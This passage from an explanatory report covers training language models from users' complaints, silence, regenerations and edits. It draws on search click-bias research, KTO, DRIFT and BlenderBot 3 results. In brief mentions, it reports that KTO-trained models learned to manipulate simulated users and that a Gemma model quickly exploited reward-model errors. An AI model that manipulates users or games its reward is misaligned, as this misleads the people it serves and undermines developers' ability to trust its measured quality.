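| d̂ = 0.5, â = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| d̂ = 0.1, â = 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.47 |

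Real training takes smaller steps and ends at somewhat different points, but these also depend on where it began.

If the updates treated each response separately and started from the same guess for all of them, responses with more complaints would always end up with a higher d̂, which is how the naive method ranks them. ImplicitRM can improve on that ranking only through what its networks infer from similarities between responses.

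Wang and colleagues' proof that their loss is unbiased is consistent with this, because it requires group weights that nobody could calculate without knowing the true d and a.

### What selects one solution in practice

Neural networks calculate d̂ and â from features rather than setting them separately for each response, so the choice of features can determine whether the data separate good answers from quiet users. If the propensity network took only the interface as input, it would assign the same propensity to any two answers in the same interface, and any difference in their complaint rates would have to come from d̂.

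ImplicitRM has no such restriction. Its two networks are the same size and receive the same numerical summary of the prompt and response. If they exchanged outputs, every predicted complaint rate would stay the same. Nothing in the log makes one network learn satisfaction and the other the disposition to act, so what each one learns depends on the random starting weights and other details of training.

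The pretrained language model that produces the summary may help separate good answers from quiet users. The default model was already a reward model, so its summaries probably make quality easy to infer, but both networks can use them.

### When search data can separate the two

Search researchers have the same problem, since a click rate is also a product of two unknowns. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example with four results, A to D, and two rankings:

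| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A, 90% click | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| Second ranking | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

If everyone examines rank 1, then A has a relevance of 0.9, B has a relevance of 0.8, and users examine rank 2 with probability 0.8. C must be twice as relevant as D, but its relevance could be anything from 0.4 to 1. At 0.4 it belongs in third place, and at 1 in first. Showing C or D at rank 1 or 2 and recording enough clicks would determine the relevance of both.

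Oosterhuis proves that, given unlimited data, a click model finds the true relevance if and only if no other relevance values fit the data equally well. He adds that this condition is hard to check for complex models. ImplicitRM fails it when its networks can fit each response freely.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies when a ranker and a bias model can be separated. It analyses two-tower models, which are common in industry. One network scores a result's relevance from its content, another scores its visibility from its rank, and the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. A developer could raise the visibility score of rank 3 by any amount and lower the relevance scores of everything at rank 3 by the same amount, without changing any prediction. But if one of those results also appears at rank 1, it has the same relevance score there, so the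 same shift has to apply to both ranks to keep the predictions unchanged.

Each rank can be drawn as a point, with a line between two ranks if the same result for the same query has appeared at both. Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that a dataset identifies relevance and examination, up to a common scale, if these lines connect all the ranks. Oosterhuis's example has a line between ranks 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, but none joining the two pairs. Hager and colleagues extend the argument to two-tower models, where one constant remains undetermined but doesn't affect the order of results.

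They also prove that similar results at different ranks can replace identical ones, provided the relevance model gives similar scores to results with similar features. In simulations with a million search sessions and a ranking that never changed, models that calculated relevance from features recovered the position bias, but a model with a separate relevance value for each result did not.

Similarity is less reliable when there are many features, because two results are then less likely to be close in all of them. A flexible network can also give very different scores to nearly identical results. The task is even harder when bias has more causes. For example, five ranks, three content types and two devices produce 30 combinations, and the data have to connect them all.

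Chat developers could use the same approach if similar responses appeared in several interfaces and only the interface affected the propensity to complain. But users also complain more readily about some faults than others, and those faults are in the text that the satisfaction network takes as input. No amount of overlap between interfaces can separate the text's effect on satisfaction from its effect on the propensity to complain.

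### How the system's own choices confound the estimates

A search engine puts the results it scores as relevant at the top, where people look most. Several studies found that two-tower models performed worse when a better engine had collected the clicks, which worried developers who were trying to improve their engines.

Hager and colleagues show that the engine's choices have no effect on the final estimates if the model can describe the users' behaviour exactly and the data identify its parameters. Problems arise when the model makes systematic errors that are related to where the engine put each result. In one simulation, the old engine used all 136 features of each result, but the new model was given only 100 of them. The new model then wrongly estimated how much rank affected clicks, and it did worse when the engine varied its rankings less.

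A partial fix was to weight each case by one over the probability that the engine would show that result at that rank. This removed the extra error due to the engine, but not the error due to the missing features. The weighting couldn't help when the engine always used the same ranking.

A chat product can cause the same confusion. Suppose a company sends difficult questions to its strongest model and shows a prominent complaint button only there. If the reward model's training data doesn't include the button, the reward model may learn to predict dissatisfaction from the strongest model's style. The company should therefore record which model and interface each user had, and why.

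Even complete records don't help if quality changes the propensity. Oosterhuis shows that an estimate that corrects each click separately can't be unbiased when the correction depends on the relevance of the result, because the developer would already need to know the relevance to estimate it. Glaring faults in chat responses create the same difficulty because they make the propensity depend on quality.

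### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most of the evidence for these corrections came from simulated clicks until the Chinese search company Baidu released logs of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions. Experts had also graded the results for about 7,000 queries. The dataset's creators tried four standard corrections and found that none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

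Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* because the first one had serious flaws. A random ranking had scored better than all the models in the first test, and the propensities used there came from a software library instead of Baidu's data. Hager and colleagues measured the propensities from results that had appeared at several ranks. They trained on about 1.8 million sessions, tuned each method with equal care and compared the rankings with the experts' grades.

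The table shows DCG@10, an unscaled version of nDCG@10, so scores can exceed 1. These models used features from a language model that the team had trained on Baidu's data. A random ranking scored 6.69.

| How training compared results | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.55 | Weighting 7.44, two-tower 7.64, RegressionEM 7.66 |
| All results on a page | 7.84 | Weighting 7.89, joint learning 7.89 |
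| Pairs, by their effect on the ranking | 8.23 | Pairwise debiasing 8.22 |

Joint learning, a method from Ai and colleagues, alternates between estimating propensities and estimating relevance. RegressionEM uses the same kind of update as ImplicitRM, but its propensity model takes only the rank as input. The corrections changed the scores by at most about 0.1, while the choice of training loss changed them by nearly 0.7. BM25, a simple word-matching formula from the 1990s, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

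Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training language models from scratch, where the effects were larger and mostly harmful. Weighting lowered the score from 8.48 to 7.45 for models that compared all results on a page, and from 7.25 to 6.30 for models that took one result at a time. The two-tower method raised the score of the one-at-a-time models from 7.25 to 7.46.

The team doubts that a lack of identifiability explains these results. Four methods of estimating the propensities gave fairly similar estimates, and all showed that users paid much more attention to the top of the page. Corrected models also predicted clicks better than uncorrected ones, but they didn't produce better rankings according to the experts.

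Users and experts may have valued different things. An expert judges a result in isolation, while a user may be partway through a longer search. The test set also included much weaker results than the training data, and only about 13% of its queries appeared in the training logs. Finally, users' behaviour may depend on more than rank.

The test covers only Baidu's search engine, but a reward model trained on complaint logs can have the same problem. It can predict complaints better, with propensities that several methods agree on, and still be no better at judging answers. Experts' grades revealed the problem at Baidu, and developers who use complaint logs need a similar outside check. They also have to decide whether experts or users are the better judges, because the two may disagree.

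Newer work on Baidu's data reports small gains from more detailed models of behaviour. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out that only about 1.2% of sessions with clicks had more than two clicks, although most results were relevant. Users often stop once they find what they need, leaving other good results unclicked even after seeing them. The team added a second propensity for the whole page, then trained on about 485,000 sessions and measured nDCG@10.

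| Method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Propensity ratio scoring | 0.409 |
| BM25 | 0.477 |
| Weighting by rank | 0.493 |
| No correction | 0.495 |
| Joint learning | 0.495 |
| Best earlier method, which also uses the other clicks on the page | 0.500 |
| Page and rank propensities combined | 0.502 |

Propensity ratio scoring, which had slightly improved search in Gmail, did much worse on Baidu's data than no correction. It treats an unclicked result near the top as probably irrelevant, because the user probably saw it. But Baidu's ranker was good enough that many of these results were relevant. Similarly, a chat user who sees three faults may report only one, and reward model training shouldn't treat the other two as acceptable.

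### What random variation and known features can settle

Suppose that the two explanations at the start describe two real answers. The first has d = 0.4 and users mostly see it in an app that hides the complaint button in a menu, where a = 0.05. The second has d = 0.1 and mostly appears where the button is in plain view, where a = 0.2. Both have complaint rates of 2%. If the developer instead assigns the button's position at random, each answer appears with both:

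| | Button in a menu | Button in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2% complain | 8% complain |
| Second answer | 0.5% complain | 2% complain |

Within each column, the first answer draws four times as many complaints, so it leaves four times as many users dissatisfied. This works because the button changes a but not d. The absolute levels are still unknown, since d = 0.2 and 0.05 with propensities of 0.1 and 0.4 would produce the same table, but they aren't needed to rank the answers.

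The comparison also assumes that, once the button is in the same place, dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain about either answer. If the first answer's faults are easier to see, randomizing the button's position won't reveal it. The developer could then ask a small random sample of users to rate the answer before they continue. If nearly everyone gives an honest rating, a is close to 1 in that sample and the complaint rate is close to d.

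The developer can also separate the two quantities without an experiment by using a feature known to affect only one of them. If some people use the app with the hidden button for reasons unrelated to their questions or standards, the developer can compare the same kinds of answers across both apps. The developer can't confirm from the log that the reasons are unrelated, and needs to know how people choose the app.

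### Why a few trusted labels help so much

A few trusted labels can distinguish explanations that more data on silence cannot. If the developer asks 100 randomly chosen users whether an answer met their needs, about 40 will say no when d = 0.4, and about 10 when d = 0.1. These counts typically vary by chance by about 5 and 3 users, so the developer can almost always tell which explanation is right. The developer can then estimate a by dividing the complaint rate by the estimated d.

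The developer can apply this propensity to other answers only if users are equally likely to report faults in them. Even within one type of task, the labelled sample should include both glaring and subtle faults. The developer needs some labels for each group that may have its own propensity, but far fewer than judging every answer would require.

### Repeated reports of one fault

City officials have the same problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to distinguish between these explanations. It studies New York's 311 service, which receives over 3 million reports a year, and similar data from Chicago.

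The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there. From then on, any further reports depend only on how readily people report it, and no longer on how often trees fall. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the best estimate is

λ = further reports / total time observed after the first reports.

Liu and colleagues prove that without duplicate reports, the data can't separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. To estimate the reporting rate λ, they count the duplicates filed after a problem's first report, until the city inspects or repairs it or a fixed maximum time passes. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported problems, and the city observes each problem for ten days, which gives 1,000 days of observation per neighbourhood. Residents of one file 50 duplicates, so λ is 0.05 per day and a new problem waits 20 days on average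 for its first report. Residents of the other file 150, and the average wait is about seven days. If the city counted only first reports, the two neighbourhoods would look identical.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. People in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as people in Queens. Hazards were also reported faster, as were problems in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates. A city that responds to reports in the order they arrive would therefore tend to serve those neighbourhoods sooner.

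A chat developer can use the same idea when many users encounter the same fault, such as a broken file upload or a wrong refund policy that the assistant repeats. After the first confirmed complaint, the developer counts how many of the next users with that fault also complain. If 33 of the next 1,000 do, a user has about a 3.3% chance of noticing the fault and reporting it. Surveys can't provide this figure, because people who overlooked an error will say they were satisfied.

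The developer must leave out the first complaint about each fault when estimating the reporting rate. Suppose 20 users encounter each fault and each has a 3.3% chance of reporting it. Only about half of the faults will get a report, and those will average 1.35 complaints each. Dividing 1.35 by 20 gives 6.7%, twice the true rate, because faults that nobody reported aren't in the sample. With the correct rate, the developer can work out that about as many faults went unreported as reported.

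Most chat responses are unique, so developers would have to group faults that are similar but not identical. If a group mixes obvious and subtle faults, most of its first complaints will concern the obvious ones, and the estimated reporting rate will be too high for the subtle ones. Developers should also count repeated complaints from one person only once, as Liu and colleagues did with anonymised caller records from the parks department. An error that no user can detect never gets a first complaint, so the method cannot count it.

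## How can a model be trained when most labels are complaints?

A complaint log holds many responses that users disliked and few that they clearly liked. Even with a good estimate of how often each response disappoints people, a developer still has to use the complaints to train the policy to write better responses in place of the bad ones. Many methods do this by training the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

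### Why pushing down disliked responses is not enough

Let p(x) be the probability that the policy writes response x to its prompt. One way to train on complaints is to lower log p(x) for every response that drew one. This makes other responses more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, but the complaint doesn't show which responses those should be.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt and writes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. These probabilities come from adjustable scores called logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One training step of size 1 against C lowers C's logit by 1 − p(C) = 0.9. It also raises the logits of A and B by their own probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2.

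| Response | Before | After a step against C | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 83% | 59% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 13% |

The step against C also made B less likely, and A gained all the probability that B and C lost. After five such steps, A's probability would be 99.4%. If B is the best answer and A has a fault that few users notice, training on the complaint about C has made the policy worse.

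*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the disliked response gets less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, to whole responses. Training on old complaints is especially prone to the effect, because they often concern responses that the current policy would rarely write.

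The loss also has no lower limit. Cutting p(C) from 1% to 0.01% lowers log p(C) by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps pushing against text that the policy has almost stopped writing, and since all responses share one network, the push can damage other text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which is about making models forget things, replaces this loss with one that levels off. Apart from a constant factor, it is

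log(1 + (p(x)/p₀(x))^β),

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x. As p(x) falls, both the loss and the push approach zero. This limits the damage, but the developer still has no control over what the policy writes instead.

A preferred response would supply the missing direction. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, uses the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) as the score, so the policy acts as its own reward model. But DPO doesn't fully prevent squeezing. The preferred response can become less likely during training along with the rejected one, a known fault that *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces to the part of the loss that pushes the rejected response down. That part may still be worth keeping, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language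 Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it helps DPO generalise better than imitating good answers alone.

### KTO: good and bad labels without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a loss for responses that each carry a single label, good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Let

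s(x) = log(p(x)/p₀(x)),

which measures how much likelier the policy has made x than it was at the start. The reference point z₀ is KL(policy ‖ starting model), the average of s over the policy's own responses. The loss is

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s(x) − z₀))) for a good response, and
- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(x)))) for a bad one.

The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable responses, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The loss for an undesirable response stays between 0 and λ_U, so the policy can reduce it by only a limited amount, however unlikely it makes the response.

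The reference point, z₀, discourages broad shifts in the policy's behaviour, because if such a shift makes a good response more likely, z₀ also rises and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss substantially, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good response. Sampling enough responses to calculate z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a training batch with the response to the next prompt, average s over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

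KTO also learns little from responses whose s is far from z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a response labelled "good" whose s is far below z₀ may have the wrong label. It is less helpful when the wrong labels come from dissatisfied users who stay silent. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so s is zero for every response and wrongly labelled silences count as much as correctly labelled ones.

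### Handling a 50-to-1 imbalance

Let n_D and n_U be the numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best when

λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) is between 1 and 1.5.

Suppose a log contains 5,000 complaints and 100 thumbs-up. With λ_U = 1, the rule puts λ_D between 50 and 75. At 50, the 100 good examples have a total weight of 5,000, the same as the complaints. If the developer instead counts every silence as good, and there are 50 silences for each complaint, good examples outnumber complaints. The rule then sets λ_D to 1 and λ_U between 33 and 50.

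The weights matter even when the data are balanced. In tests with equal numbers of good and bad examples, doubling λ_D lowered the mathematics score from 53.5 to 43.0, and halving it lowered the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic answers.

The KTO paper tested unbalanced data by discarding 90% of the good examples while training Llama-7B, a small language model, and setting λ_D to 13.33. KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. Another test used only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons against reference answers, and a DPO model trained on all the data won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

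These results show that KTO doesn't need pairs, but a ratio of 50 to 1 is well beyond the 10 to 1 tested. The experiments also used labels from preference datasets and discarded good examples at random, whereas users choose when to press a button.

Class weights balance the total weights of good and bad labels but don't correct any labels. In the log with 100 thumbs-up, one careless thumbs-up counts as much as 50 complaints. If silences count as good, the bad responses among them stay mislabeled at any weight. KTO also gives every complaint the same weight by default, so it ignores differences in the complaint propensity a(x). Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that weights could vary between examples, so a developer could multiply each complaint's weight by 1/a(x).

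"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends DPO for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may ignore difficult examples that the policy needs to learn from. Neither method can determine why a user approved of an answer, and models trained with KTO on feedback from simulated users have learned to manipulate those users.

### Learning from negative feedback alone

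Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, show how to train a policy when every label is negative. They start from the policy a developer would ideally want, which writes each response in proportion to

p₀(x) × P(good | x).

This keeps the starting model's habits but removes each response to the extent that it is bad. Since P(good | x) = 1 − P(bad | x), the same target can be written as p₀(x) − p₀(x) × P(bad | x). Fitting a policy to the first part means imitating the starting model, and fitting it to the second part means making bad responses less likely. With only negative labels, the policy therefore maximises

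−(average log p(x) over bad responses) − β × KL(starting model ‖ policy).

The KL term keeps training stable. Ordinary RLHF uses KL(policy ‖ starting model), which averages over the responses the policy currently produces. This method averages over the starting model's responses instead, so it penalizes the policy for making any of them much less likely, including those the policy no longer produces.

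In the example with three responses, if users are dissatisfied with 80% of the Cs but only 10% of the As and Bs, then 17% of all responses are bad. The derivation sets β to one over that share, or 5.9. The best policy then produces A 76% of the time, B 22% and C 2%. The plain step against C also cut C to 2%, but it reduced B to 14%. With the KL term, A and B keep their original ratio and both become more likely.

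Choosing β for a complaint log means assuming what fraction of responses were bad. If dissatisfied users complain 5% of the time whatever the response, the complaints still have the right mix of As, Bs and Cs, and β = 5.9 still gives the right policy. But a developer who takes silence for approval would think that only 0.85% of responses were bad and set β to 118, and training would barely change the policy. If a(x) varies, the mix is wrong and no value of β can correct it.

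When positive labels are available too, the full objective is

α × (average log p over good responses) − (1 − α) × (average log p over bad responses) − β × KL(starting model ‖ policy),

where α sets the balance between the two kinds of feedback. In simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 2. Learning from bad examples alone required a β above 1, and without the KL term the policy could quickly collapse. Learning from good examples alone worked at any β.

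They also trained a robot policy to stack objects, using 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. A separate model labelled the steps in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate good steps only | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts, with extra weight on good steps | 26 |
| Imitate all attempts, but push away from bad steps | 77 |
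| All three signals | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues built this dataset to make the effect strong, and they expect a smaller one in more natural data. They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model labelled the top two good and the bottom two bad. Training on only the bad responses raised the reward if β was large enough, but training on both kinds raised it faster. The model trained on both kinds was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model, and partway through training its answers got worse according to GPT-4, which acted as an independent judge.

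In that experiment, unlike in a complaint log, every response had a label and came from the current model. The method also needs an accurate estimate of the KL term, which language model developers can calculate token by token.

### Pairs from regenerations

A developer can also give each complaint a partner and train on pairs. After a regeneration, the usual choice is to treat the second answer as better. Suppose the user really was dissatisfied with the first answer and the second is an independent attempt by the same model. If the second satisfies the user, the pair is right. If it doesn't, the pair is right about half the time. The share of correct pairs is then

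(1 − d) + d/2 = 1 − d/2,

where d is the chance that a new attempt also fails. With d = 0.3, 85% of the pairs are right. On difficult prompts where d = 0.8, only 60% are, and users probably regenerate most often on those prompts. Regenerating out of curiosity lowers the share further.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) avoids this assumption by counting a retry only against the first response. A reward model that predicted retries lengthened conversations by 9% when trained on 1.5 million examples and by 21% when trained on 12 million. A model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened them by 51%. Measuring conversation length favours the second model, which rewards continued conversation directly, and a longer conversation isn't necessarily a better one.

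If the user explains what was wrong, the next answer is more likely to be better, but it also answers a different request. Someone who asks for a summary and then writes "shorter, please" may prefer the second version. Training on that preference without the follow-up would teach the policy to shorten everyone's summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore compared regenerated answers with and without the follow-up in the reward model's prompt.

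Other methods write a better answer after the user has responded. For *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 summarised what a dissatisfied user seemed to want, and then either GPT-4 or the policy wrote the preferred answer with that summary as an instruction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, the model revises its own answer using the user's follow-up. The Meta team behind this method discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and filtered the remaining data for quality. This filtering increased the training gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on tests based on real users' conversations, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks.

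So most of the benefit depended on an existing reward model. The pairs also reflected users' objections less directly than they seem to, because users had objected to ChatGPT's original answers, which the team then replaced with ones from Llama, the model it was training.

### Pairs from edits

An edited answer is a safer choice for the preferred side of a pair, because the user made the edits to improve it. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for professional translation, where editors correct a machine's draft. The best results came from training the model first to imitate the edited versions and then on the pairs.

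Edits can also be efficient training data. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, 277 pairs of an original answer and its revision improved a small model more than 277 ordinary comparisons of two answers. Splitting the revisions into 1,303 single steps helped slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The revisions were based on feedback from paid annotators, who had fewer unrelated motives than users who edit answers.

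Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, state formally what has to be true. Their balance equation is

P(user changes x to x′) / P(user changes x′ to x) = p*(x′) / p*(x),

where p* is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy would write x′ three times as often as x, users must be three times as likely to change x to x′ as the reverse. Given this assumption, the pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model. It fails when a user changes a correct answer for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as deciding to write to someone else.

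Misra and colleagues tested several ways of learning from user edits, with a language model playing the user. The simulated users were either thorough editors, who fixed everything they disliked, or partial editors, who fixed only some of it. The table shows how much a thorough editor still had to change after training, relative to the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
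|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on the pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation helped little with summaries when the training edits were partial, because the edited answers still had faults. DPO only needs the edited answer to be better than the original, but it made summaries worse in one case. Policies trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetition. The simulated users always edited towards a fixed set of preferences, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a later version is no better than the earlier one.

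### DRIFT: real complaints against fresh answers

Most complaints come with neither an edit nor a useful second version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, keep the response that the user disliked as the rejected side and ask the current policy for the preferred side. After a short warm start, each round of training

1. takes every logged response that drew dissatisfaction,
2. samples a new response to the same prompt from the current policy,
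3. trains the policy for one pass with DPO to prefer the new response, and
4. passes the updated policy to the next round.

The data came from WildFeedback's labels for 88,920 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 had used conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to derive rules for recognising satisfaction, then applied those rules to the rest. It found dissatisfaction in about 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. In 491 cases, a dissatisfied user was satisfied with the revised answer, and these pairs of answers were used for the warm start.

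Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. SPIN uses answers that satisfied users as the preferred examples and the policy's own samples as the rejected ones. In IterDPO, the policy generates both answers and is given the complaint only when it generates the preferred one. The table shows results after two rounds. WildBench consists of difficult questions from real users, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, here adjusted for length.

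| Method | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Warm start only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| SPIN, about 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| IterDPO, about 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 56.6 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
| DRIFT, about 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| IterDPO, about 11,000 examples | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
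| DRIFT, about 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

DRIFT did best on WildBench at both model sizes, 7B and 14B, but the evidence from AlpacaEval 2 is weaker. There, DRIFT with all the data raised the win rate by about 9 points at each size, but by only 3.0 and 1.4 points after adjusting for answer length. The warm start alone did about as well on the adjusted measure. Part of the unadjusted gain may reflect a preference for long answers, since DRIFT's answers on WildBench were 10% longer than the original model's at 7B and 22% longer at 14B.

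DRIFT's training remained stable for longer than that of SPIN or IterDPO. Over five rounds with the 7B model, DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was 51.2 in the fifth, while SPIN and IterDPO declined after the first. Wang and colleagues explain that when the chosen and rejected responses both come from the same policy, they become more alike, which leaves DPO less difference to learn from. In DRIFT, the rejected responses stay fixed while the policy improves.

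As with regenerations, DRIFT works only if the fresh answer is better than the disliked one often enough. In the main experiments, the prompt for the fresh answer included the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. Removing both lowered the two-round WildBench score only from 51.7 to 51.0, so the method hardly depended on what users had said.

The complaints may not account for all of the gain. The rejected answers came from ChatGPT and the preferred ones from Qwen, so the policy could have learned to avoid ChatGPT's style along with its mistakes. Rerunning the training with random ChatGPT answers as the rejected ones would show how much the complaints contributed.

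### What each method assumes about silence

| Method | What it does with silent cases | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| KTO, with silence labelled good | Makes them more likely | Silent users are satisfied |
| KTO, with thumbs-up as the good labels | Discards them | Praised answers are a fair contrast to disliked ones |
| Negative feedback with a KL term | Preserves the starting model's habits | Responses without complaints are worth keeping |
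| Imitating edited answers | Copies answers that users left alone | An unedited answer is a good example |
| DPO on edits | Learns nothing from unedited answers | Edited answers are representative |
| DRIFT and regeneration pairs | Discard them | Reported faults are the ones that need fixing |

DPO automatically ignores unedited answers. Both sides of the pair are identical, so the update that raises the answer's probability cancels the one that lowers it. A method that learns from the size of the edit treats an unedited answer as perfect, because the size is zero.

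Discarding silence avoids false "good" labels, but it also removes the base rate. If 60% of disliked answers contain bullet points, that is evidence against bullet points only if fewer than 60% of all answers contain them. DRIFT partly restores the base rate, because its fresh answers show how often the current policy uses bullet points on the same prompts. The comparison is less reliable if a different model wrote the disliked answers. KTO with thumbs-up compares disliked answers with praised ones, which may come from different users and tasks. If programmers complain while people who ask for poems give praise, the policy may learn to avoid features that are merely common in answers to programmers.

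None of these methods corrects for unequal propensities to complain by default. In the earlier example, two equally dissatisfied groups produced about 20 and 2 complaints, so DRIFT would build about ten times as many pairs from the first group. Weighting each pair by 1/a(x) would restore the balance, but it would put very large weights on the second group's few complaints.

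## Did training on real users' reactions improve models?

Several teams have improved a model by training it on real users' reactions, but the raw reactions alone helped little. The best results came when a reward model or another language model sorted the reactions first, and some of the improvement came from paid annotators or a stronger model. Meta tested users' reactions in a product with millions of users and decided not to use them directly as a reward.

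### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website in August 2022. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply and give a reason for a thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users reacted to about 4% of the 2.8 million replies, and likes were about as common as dislikes. Crowdworkers then judged samples of the replies, with three votes per reply.

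| User's reaction | Replies | Share that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

If the crowdworkers' verdicts can stand in for the users', these figures are enough to estimate rates that normally can't be worked out from a complaint log. About 18% of all replies were bad, compared with 17.5% of those without a reaction, so silence was almost no evidence of quality. Users disliked 5.8% of the bad replies and 1.2% of the good ones, so the complaint propensity a is about 0.058 and the false complaint rate f is about 0.012. Nearly half of all dislikes went to replies that the crowdworkers considered good, and in some of these cases the users probably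 did disagree with the crowdworkers.

Xu and colleagues trained reward models to sort messages into good and bad, and tested them on messages where all three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, from a set of 94,428, was right 80.7% of the time. Dropping users whose reactions often contradicted the model's predictions raised accuracy to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' labels, from a set of only 22,928, reached 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%.

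The team then compared ways of using the feedback to train a smaller BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. They trained on bad replies with the Cringe loss, which makes each token of the reply less likely relative to a plausible alternative.

| Added training signal | Share of replies that the reward model called good | Word overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All of the chatbot's past replies, imitated | 84.2% | 16.6 |
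| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training directly on users' thumbs ratings made the replies less like the experts'. Training with a reward model built from the same ratings worked better, probably because the reward model could label the 96% of replies that had no reaction and smooth out careless clicks. The full reward model was also trained on data from crowdworkers and safety datasets. The scores in the middle column are biased in favour of the last two rows, because the model that scored the replies also supplied the training labels for those rows.

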